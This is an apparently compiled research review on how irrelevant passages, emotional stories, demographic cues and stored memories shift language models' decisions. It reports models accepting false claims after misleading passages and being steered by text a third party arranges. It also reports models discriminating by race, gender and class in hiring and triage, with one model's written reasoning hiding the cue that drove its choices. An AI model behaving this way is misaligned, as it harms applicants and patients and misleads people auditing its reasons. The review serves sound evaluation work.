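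Two effects may be involved. Any added text might make a model less confident, which would favor the option it normally rejects, and mentioning a product might make the model more likely to choose it. These effects would add together when the reviews were about the wrong product and roughly cancel when they were about the right one. Reviews of a third product would test this, but the experiment didn't include any.

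Text chosen for its effect steers decisions far more often than ordinary text does. In *JevOut*, adding a neutral sentence changed only 2 to 8% of correct decisions to a particular wrong one, while additions that the researchers found through a deliberate search changed most of them. This difference matters when a third party arranges what an assistant reads.

### False claims about wind energy

In the last set of tasks, models read a passage about an everyday activity unrelated to wind power, then accepted or rejected nine false statements about wind power, such as the claim that turbine gearbox oil has to be changed every 500 hours. Acceptance of the false statements rose from 13.7% to 28.2% on average, and it rose in all five models and for all nine claims.

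To test whether the passages simply made models readier to accept anything, Zheng and colleagues paired each false statement with a true one on the same subject. Acceptance of the true statements rose only from 88.6% to 88.8%. It had less room to rise, but a general push toward "accept" as strong as the one on the false statements would have raised it to about 95%. If the models had merely become less sure of everything, it would have fallen. A mixture of the two effects could still produce these figures, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate a particular weakness for falsehoods.

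The paper describes the passages as providing no support for the claims, which seems too strong for the one it prints. That passage is about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent, complete changes of lubricating fluid. It isn't about wind energy, but it closely parallels the false statement about turbine oil. For a reader who knows nothing about turbines, one gearbox that needs constant oil changes is slight evidence about another. The models still made real errors, since they accepted more falsehoods, but the example suggests that they reasoned too freely by analogy. That is a narrower fault than being swayed by text with no bearing on the claim.

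### Tool messages, thinking and reminders

In the experiments so far, the passage was in a user message. An assistant that searches the web receives pages in a separate kind of message, marked as a tool result. If models treated tool results as less reliable than user messages, the effect should be smaller when the passage is in a tool result.

Zheng and colleagues tried this with the five open models on the caution choices. Four still moved in the expected directions, but Mistral became less cautious after reading about failures. The researchers rightly conclude that a tool message doesn't reliably block a passage's influence, but their figures also show a large reduction. Averaged over the five models, the shift toward caution after reports of failure fell from 28.9 points to 8.1, and the shift away from caution after reports of success fell from 21.1 to 10.4. Without Mistral, the shift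 after reports of failure still fell by more than half. The test changed the passage's position and the conversation's structure along with the label, so it can't show which of these changes helped.

Reasoning before answering strengthened the effect of the success reports on Qwen3-32B, the only model tested with reasoning, from 31.3 to 54.8 points. The effect of the failure reports grew from 24.4 to 30.2 points, which could be chance. With made-up words, reasoning had instead steadied models' answers.

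The researchers read 48 of the model's chains of thought. The model used the passage to support its recommendation in all of them, and in 25 it first acknowledged some limit to the evidence. In one chain, the model noted that a report about proofreading suggested a correlation and not a rule, then relied on it anyway to recommend publishing after a single proofread. In another, it claimed, with no support from the prompt, that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report. A chain of thought may not reveal what produced an answer, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't prove its cause.

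Reminders helped a little. Adding "Please remain objective when answering this question" to the Reddit tasks reduced the gap between opposing opinions by 15 to 20%. For the caution choices, telling models to evaluate external information critically appeared to cut the effect of the failure reports by 37%, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The same instruction did not reduce the effect of the success reports.

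The 37% also looks less impressive once the baseline is included. The figures are the average rates at which the five open models chose the less cautious option, in percent:

| | No passage | After reports of failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| With the reminder | 34.2 | 25.4 | 8.8 |

The reminder made models more cautious even when there was no external information to evaluate. The gap closed because the first column fell further than the second, and the answers given after the failure reports moved further from the original baseline. A reminder that made a model choose caution every time would reduce the gap to zero without improving its judgment. Zheng and colleagues call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". Testing whether a reminder improves decisions requires trying it on tasks with right answers, with and without the passage. Zheng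 and colleagues didn't test either reminder on the shopping tasks or the wind claims.

They suggest a different remedy, making the final decision in a fresh context that contains only the criteria and the relevant facts, but they haven't tested it. All their tests were short, with the passage immediately before the question. In a longer task, the effect of a single passage could fade as other material arrives, or it could build up.

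### Unpleasant stories and moral judgment

Shaw and colleagues found that emotional stories similarly shifted models' answers to moral questions. They assembled 60 distractors, half stories and half images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. A neutral one describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo. They put the stories before questions from three benchmarks and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

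In the first benchmark, a model chooses between two actions. Some of the cases are clear, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the decent action from 96.2% to 66.0%, the largest fall in this test. But a neutral story reduced it to 75.1% and a pleasant one to 74.0%, so about two-thirds of the fall came from adding any story at all, and about nine points came from the unpleasantness. The other models barely changed on the clear cases. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 100.0% to 98.6%. On dilemmas where either action breaks some moral rule, all four models shifted by 10 to 21 points on average, counting shifts in both directions.

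The second benchmark asks for a verdict on someone else's behaviour, and here the content of the story mattered much more. The table shows the average probability of the verdict "It's wrong", in percent:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
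| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

After an unpleasant story, Gemma condemned nearly everything. GPT-4.1 shifted by 31.5 points, slightly more than Llama and clearly more than Qwen. This is an exception to Shaw and colleagues' observation that effects were smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the other models, which holds for most of their results. Larger models weren't always more resistant, either. On the clear cases in the first benchmark, unpleasant stories lowered the score of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma by 11 points and that of the 4-billion version by only 2.

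The third benchmark uses longer conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models' judgments still shifted, but in no consistent direction. Unpleasant stories made Qwen much less likely to blame the person posting (from 55.1% to 37.0%). GPT-4.1 became slightly more likely to do so (from 8.3% to 12.4%), though this could be chance. A long post already contains plenty of emotion and irrelevant detail, so one more story may have less effect.

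The researchers tried images only on the first benchmark, where they had weaker effects in mostly the same directions. On that benchmark's clear cases, telling models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances made no consistent difference. With this instruction, the average shift after an unpleasant story fell from 1.4 to 1.1 points for GPT-4.1 but rose from 30.7 to 32.1 for Llama.

### Images that models were told to disregard

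Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, expected an effect of this kind but didn't find one. They gave 13 image-reading models 200 sentences containing phrases like "kicked the bucket" and asked how figurative each phrase was, on a four-label scale. Each sentence came with no picture, a picture of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, or a picture of the opposite meaning. They told the models to judge from the sentence alone and ignore the picture.

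Adding pictures changed the labels, but not toward the meanings they showed. A picture of the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went toward the meaning in the picture, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

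Agreement with the human majority stayed at about 54% throughout, so changes for the better must have offset changes for the worse. Many of the changes were also minor. In the seven models closest to human annotators, 71% of the label differences between the two pictures did not cross the line between figurative and literal. For GPT-5.2, the pictures changed about 10% of labels, hardly more than the 7.7% changed by editing the prompt. Each person saw only one version of each sentence, so it is unknown how often a human's label would have changed. All the pictures related to the phrase, so it is also unknown whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect.

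*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found a similar difference in text between the effect of a message's presence and the effect of its content. In six of eight models, an earlier user message showing a cognitive bias made the model's answers more biased than no earlier message did. But in six of the eight, the biased message produced less bias than a neutral message in the same position. The neutral message was enough to raise bias, and most of the models seem to have partly corrected for bias when it was obvious.

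### Is the passage a hint?

All these experiments assume that the added text is irrelevant, but a model could reasonably treat it as relevant. In most of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the passage came in a user message that began "Read the following external document", and the question followed. A person given a document and then a question will assume that the two are connected. On this view, a model that uses the passage is following the user's apparent intent, and the prompt is misleading.

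Psychologists had this argument about people decades ago. In a well-known experiment, participants read a description of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer, knowing that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They relied on the description, even though it told them little, and neglected the 30%. In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) suspected that participants trusted the experimenter to supply useful information. They repeated the experiment with 44 students. The average estimate was 76% when a psychologist had supposedly written the description, and 40% when a computer had supposedly picked the same sentences at random.

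The result reversed when the researchers presented the task as a problem in statistics. The estimate was then 55% for the written description and 74% for the random one. This second difference could be chance, or it may be that random sampling sounds reliable to someone thinking about statistics. In both cases, the participants seem to have asked themselves what the information was for. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that experiments that present irrelevant information as if it were relevant overestimate how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

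Later work on people is divided. Much of it concerns the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reported that the effect disappeared from judgments about a product once participants had reason to doubt that normal rules of conversation applied. *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed the data and found at most weak support for a conversational explanation. *The dilution effect*, a study using witness testimony, minimised conversational cues and still found dilution. The effect was stronger when the irrelevant details came from unreliable witnesses, the opposite of what one would expect if it arose because people trusted the speaker to be helpful.

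For models, the hint explanation works best on the caution choices and the Reddit opinions, where no rule determined the answer and the user had supplied the passage. It also predicts the large drop in the effect when the passage came from a tool. It doesn't justify the size of the effect, though. The insurer's digest came with a disclaimer that it concerned unrelated processes. A sensible reader who took it as a hint anyway might lean toward caution, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose caution 99.5% of the time.

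It also explains part of the moral results. The prompts told the story in the second person ("you"), followed it with the word "Later", and then asked what the model would do or how it would judge. That reads like an invitation to play a character who has just had a bad experience. One chain of thought from Qwen3 4B included the idea that an untidy roommate in the story might have put the user in a bad mood. But role-play doesn't explain why a story about brushing hair should make Llama so much less likely to do the decent thing.

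In the wind claims, a user who describes a sawmill gearbox and then asks about a turbine gearbox might well be suggesting that the two are alike. That may explain the model's answer, but it doesn't excuse it, because the model has to say whether the statement is true, and a hint from the user doesn't make it true.

The shopping tasks are the hardest to explain this way. The user stated the rule, said which facts were authoritative, and supplied reviews that had no bearing on those facts. A user who complains about Charger B's packaging is hardly recommending it, and reviews of Charger A, which should have been the same kind of hint of interest, did not make the models choose Charger A more often. The picture experiment is nearly as hard to explain this way, because the models were told that the picture was not a hint and their labels mostly moved away from what it showed.

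Models appear to give hints too much weight, even when a passage is a fair hint. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave models a decision task designed for people, with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information, which are meant as hints and which people can read as hints. Cues that slightly changed people's choices changed the models' choices far more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of whether models understand what speakers imply, found that models often identify the right cue but infer too much from it.

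A direct test would repeat the student experiment on models, telling them that the passage had been picked at random. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Shaw and colleagues did this. If telling models this shrank the effects on the caution choices as much as it shrank the students' estimates, most of the apparent distraction in those choices would be misplaced trust in the user.

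## Do signs of race, gender or class change what models decide about people?

The name on a job application usually suggests a gender and often a race. A patient's record may state both, along with whether the patient has a job or a home. Details like these change models' decisions, typically by a few percentage points and sometimes by more than ten. Which group benefits depends on the model, the task and the way researchers signal the trait. In recent hiring experiments, models have mostly favored women and Black applicants.

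### The same résumé under two names

Researchers measure the effect by giving a model the same résumé or patient record more than once and changing only the demographic cue, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated race. Any consistent difference in the decisions must then come from the cue. Social scientists first used this paired test on human employers. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) cites field experiments in which American applicants with Black-sounding names got fewer opportunities than similarly qualified applicants with white-sounding names.

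Suppose a model screens 200 résumés under each of two names. It accepts 18 of them only under the first name and 6 only under the second, and it decides the rest the same way under both. The gap in acceptance rates is (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points, although 24 decisions changed. If the name had no effect, 24 changes would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the name probably matters.

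Testing for bias with names takes many names, because any one name can also suggest a person's age or class. An and colleagues used 300 first names, 50 for each gender in three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). They asked five older models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of their application, leaving the model to choose the outcome, and collected over 2 million emails. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in only three of the five models in the main results, although the paper describes their rate as uniformly the lowest.

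Names mattered much more when the decision was close, so a test made up of easy cases can make a model look fairer than it is. With Mistral 7B, acceptance rates across the six groups ranged from 98.2% to 99.0% for applicants described as highly qualified, and from 0.2% to 0.3% for those described as unqualified. For "somewhat qualified" applicants, they ranged from 42.9% for white women to 52.8% for white men.

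### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

An early test made the problem look fairly easy to fix. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or give someone an organ transplant. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 versions. In another set, they still gave the person's age but used a name to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

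They measured differences in log odds, because a percentage that is already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. If p is the probability of "yes", a group's discrimination score is

ln[p/(1 − p)] for the group − ln[p/(1 − p)] for a 60-year-old white man

A score of 0 means no difference. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the model had to infer the traits from names, and the effect of Black names was not statistically significant. Emotional wording in the question made the differences larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

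Adding a sentence or two to the prompt removed most of the bias. One addition said that discrimination is illegal. Another said that the personal details were included because of a technical quirk, and instructed the model to decide as if they were absent. With either addition, the average score fell to about 0.15, and the decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. When the baseline is 50%, a score of 0.15 is still a gap of nearly 4 percentage points. Tamkin and colleagues warned that their one-paragraph descriptions were simpler than the résumés and medical records people might use in practice.

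### When the employer is Meta

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in a more realistic setting. They asked models whether to interview each candidate, using the earlier scenarios and 111 real résumés from IT workers. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement about fair hiring. In the simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 points or less.

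The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the models and settings, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

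In the Meta test, the gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. The gap returned when the researchers added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer who checked the tool before adding the rule would have wrongly concluded that it was fair.

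Meta says on its careers page that it wants "as many different voices as we can get", which a model might reasonably take as a preference for minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted all the diversity language and repeated the test, but the gaps stayed about as large. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Another possible explanation is that the added details made the decisions closer. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, so a name could change more decisions. But if the names had shifted the log odds equally in both settings, a 2-point gap would have grown to only about 4 points, so closer decisions probably account for only part of the 11-point gap. The 4-point estimate is rough because it treats every résumé as equally close to the cutoff.

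### A college name and a missing reason

Karvonen and Marks also removed the candidates' names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Both pairs of colleges are in the same two cities and had broadly similar academic standing. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, so a detail that belongs on a résumé can have the same effect as a name.

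Colleges also differ in prestige and fields of study, so this comparison doesn't isolate race. The researchers' best evidence that race was involved is that the gap shrank greatly when they applied a remedy designed to neutralise the model's representations of race and gender. They built the remedy from texts unrelated to these colleges.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason for a decision. The researchers then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the demographic cue, but its reasoning never acknowledged the cue.

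In one example, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams but rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both times, Claude noted the candidate's long experience, military background and old-fashioned résumé. It concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company, but that Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would look sensible to a recruiter who saw only that one.

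This pair alone could be chance. The evidence of discrimination is that chance doesn't explain the overall gap and none of the tool's explanations mention race or gender. Someone checking the tool would have found the gap by counting its decisions but not by reading its reasons.

### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

The remedy, affine concept editing, changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space. Traits such as race and gender often correspond roughly to directions in that space, so a point's position along a direction shows how strongly the activations reflect the trait.

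Karvonen and Marks find and neutralise each direction in four steps, which they repeat at every layer:

1. They run the model on texts about two groups, such as people with Black-associated and white-associated names, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtract one average from the other. They divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
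3. They measure where each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot stands for the operation that gives a point's position along a direction.
4. Whenever the model processes new text, they move each activation v to the midpoint along u and leave its position in every perpendicular direction unchanged: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the two groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 5 moves down to 3 and one at 1 moves up to 3, leaving no difference along that direction for later calculations to use. Setting both to zero would also erase the difference, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In the researchers' preliminary tests, this simpler method left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

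Researchers took the directions from the short scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues and tested them on real résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when the college was the only sign of race.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

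Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to bias correction, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. Closing an 11-point racial gap by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 5.5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 5.5. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer using the edited model would need to check which candidates it accepts, as well as whether it treats the groups alike.

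The method also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of Claude or GPT don't have. And it would be risky in medicine, where the same edit could remove information about a patient's sex that the model needs for a correct diagnosis.

### Emergency patients in many versions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues used the same paired design to test medical decisions in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each written in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from the researchers' own institution, reports that the models sometimes changed how urgently they ranked a patient and which tests and treatments they recommended. They recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for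 high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of a patient's background instead of medical need. The account describes the changes as occasional and gives no rates, so it shows their direction more clearly than their size.

A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), does report the size of the differences. The researchers gave ten models 100 invented cases from a gastroenterology clinic, each with a control version that had no social or demographic details and 33 versions that did. The clearest differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.49 times the control odds for low-income patients, 1.48 times for unemployed patients and 1.63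 times for Black patients without housing. If the models referred 20% of the controls, odds 1.49 times as high would mean referring about 27% of low-income patients.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the rule. A doctor might think losing a job or a home is a good reason to ask about a patient's mental health, even if the patient came in with stomach pain. It is harder to think of a clinical reason to offer a scan to the richer of two patients with the same symptoms.

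In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took the records of about 190 real emergency patients and wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They asked seven models to rate the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They assumed the rating shouldn't depend on race or sex, because the triage guidelines contain no explicit rules based on either, though they accept that sex can be medically relevant.

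For identical symptoms, GPT-4o mini rated white men two-thirds of a level less urgent than Native Hawaiian women, with averages of 3.05 and 2.38. The paper says white men ranked last in every model, but its table shows this in only three of the seven, including one where they tied with Asian men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

Four of the models also rated the patients after writing out their reasoning. The table shows the difference between the most and least urgent group averages, in triage levels:

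| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Some difference between the highest and lowest of 12 averages will appear by chance. For o3-mini, the difference was 0.07. Reasoning reduced the differences in all four models but didn't remove them, and race still had a significant effect in both GPT models. These results and the return of the hiring gap under the "top 10%" rule suggest that reasoning often helps but should be tested on the exact task before anyone relies on it.

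The researchers tested old models on few patients, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own system before drawing conclusions about it.

### Which group benefits?

The studies conflict on which groups models favour. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates, whereas An and colleagues found that several older models disadvantaged Hispanic men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the study of Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication.

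The direction of the bias can change with the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models 120 real résumés under different names and pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the largest in any one field was 11 cents. Auditing only the hiring decisions would have shown a bias toward women and missed the lower pay.

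One explanation for the preference for women and minorities is that models overgeneralised from being trained to avoid racism and sexism. Tamkin and colleagues suggested this in 2023. They also suggested that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter. None of these experiments compares a model before and after that training, so they can't show whether either explanation is correct.

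Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether the preference for women also appears in a Japanese setting. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at invented Japanese companies. The same résumés scored 0.16 points higher on average under female names, equivalent to one extra point on about one résumé in six. The preference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Female candidates also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though men have historically dominated Japanese management.

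An instruction in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender did not significantly change the overall gap. The gap largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

The result shows that the preference for women extends beyond English prompts and American-style résumés. It is weaker evidence about Japan, because Claude had converted American résumés into the Japanese format and none of the models came from a Japanese developer. Studies from different countries also use different models, tasks and traits, so comparing their results can't show that the country caused any difference between them.

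### One group, several cues

Two papers from January 2026 found that the results also conflict because different signs of the same identity can have different effects. A name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement might indicate a person's race. Researchers usually pick one of these signs and treat it as a test of how the model responds to the group.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four in 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice about seeing a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender.

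Researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer to each question from its baseline, then checked whether different cues moved the same answers in the same way. When the type of cue was the same, such as names, the shifts for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the average was only 0.66. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it was meant to signal.

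The conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users while another showed a clear advantage for white users. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result on which group the model favoured in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues treat these as the rates at which a one-cue audit would get the direction wrong, though the majority result isn't necessarily right.

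This is partly because models often fail to recognize the group that a cue is meant to signal. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users cued as Black, it answered "Black" 99.3% of the time after an explicit statement of race, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time after a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time after an earlier conversation. If a test with names finds no difference, the model may be treating the groups equally, or it may not have connected the names with race.

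Cues about race, gender or class also carry other information. A dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, and a past conversation adds a subject and a lot of text. OLMo never guessed from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the wording without identifying the group, but people who write in that dialect still get different advice.

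Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models and eight kinds of writing and advice tasks. The cues were names and direct statements, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and two kinds of conversation history, one written by real people and one generated by models. For each cue, the researchers looked for differences by age, gender and race on each task, which made 24 comparisons. The number with a significant difference depended heavily on the cue:

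| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Direct statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Models showed almost no bias in response to names alone, but showed it almost everywhere in response to direct statements. In judgments of personal conflicts and in political writing, conversation histories often reversed the difference between Black and white users that direct statements produced.

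Weeber and colleagues suggest that a direct statement of identity may have a large effect partly because it looks like a request. A user who writes "I am a Black woman" before a question may want the answer to take that into account. They warn that tests using such statements may therefore overestimate the effect of identity in ordinary use. Their conversation histories are more natural, but they used only five for each group and didn't control the topics, so some of the differences they found may come from what those particular people talked about.

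Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but this figure isn't comparable to the 0.66 found by Tonneau and colleagues. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which are similar under any cue because they depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes that each cue caused. Both results are consistent with cues that change a minority of answers and don't all change the same ones.

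### What a single audit can establish

A paired test can show that one cue changed one model's decisions on a given set of cases with a given prompt. If the cue should not affect the decision, the employer or hospital has found a problem, even if the model treats the same group differently elsewhere.

Finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. The cases may have been too easy, the model may not have recognised the cue, or a later change to the prompt may bring the gap back. In the Meta test, the commercial models passed when they reasoned before answering, but failed once the researchers added a stricter hiring rule. So an audit of the model alone can't show that every product built on it is free of such gaps.

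Gerszberg and colleagues note that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit would be most informative if it used the employer's real prompt, job description and cut-off, with plenty of borderline candidates. It should also test several cues that real applicants would give, such as names, colleges and ways of writing, and report the results for each cue separately, because averaging them could hide biases in opposite directions.

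## How do earlier conversation and stored memories affect a later answer?

Some earlier conversation should change a model's answer, unlike made-up words or a review of a hotel lobby. But earlier conversation and stored memories also change answers they have no bearing on. Models repeat mistakes from their own past replies, and notes about a user make some models worse at questions about other people. The effect was milder in real accounts just before the 2026 American midterm elections, when ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly toward the user's own party.

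### When history should count

Suppose a user has told a chatbot that she is a vegetarian. If she asks for a dinner recipe, her preference adds a condition that changes the right answer. If she asks whether the body absorbs iron better from meat or from beans, the right answer is meat, whatever she eats. By the earlier definition, history is relevant if it changes the rule R, as her preference does for the recipe, or the task information X, as a correction does. For example, once a user writes that a meeting is on Friday and not Thursday, a plan for Thursday is wrong.

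A fair test includes questions to which the history is relevant and questions to which it isn't. With only the second kind, a system that never used its memory would get full marks. The tester decides in advance which kind each question is, then asks it several times with the history and several times without. The history should change the recipe but not the answer about iron.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions where certain stored notes should have had no influence and 100 questions that needed the notes. A model's skill at ignoring irrelevant notes was only weakly related to its skill at using relevant ones. GPT-5.2 misused notes least often, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of them when they were relevant.

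It is hard to tell which questions a stored memory is relevant to. For example, a note that a user fears failure may be relevant to advice about changing careers, but reasonable people could disagree about how much.

### The model's own replies

A chatbot normally rereads all its earlier replies before writing the next one. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether it needs to. They had four models write the next reply at each point in 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds, first from the full history and then from shortened versions of it. One version kept the user's messages but replaced every past reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]". GPT-5 then judged which reply in each pair was better, and it agreed with a human in 74 of 80 cases.

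The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each shortened history as with the full one:

| What the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 | 2 |
| Only the new message | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a loose standard here because it includes cases where the full history was clearly better, as long as the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Even so, a model rarely needs the full text of its old replies. The researchers classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense by themselves. Summaries also made the next reply about a quarter shorter, because the models repeated themselves less.

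The old replies in this experiment came from the original chat logs, so other models had written them. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them, while GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better without them.

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy, using 103 school arithmetic problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Models do much worse this way than when they see the whole problem at once, partly because they guess the missing details and then stick to their guesses. Omitting the model's past replies recovered some of the lost accuracy. But this test favours omission, because the user's messages together contain the entire problem.

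*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states the idea as an inequality. Let U be everything the user has written and A everything the assistant has written. When the user's messages are sufficient to solve the task, past replies do harm on average:

P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

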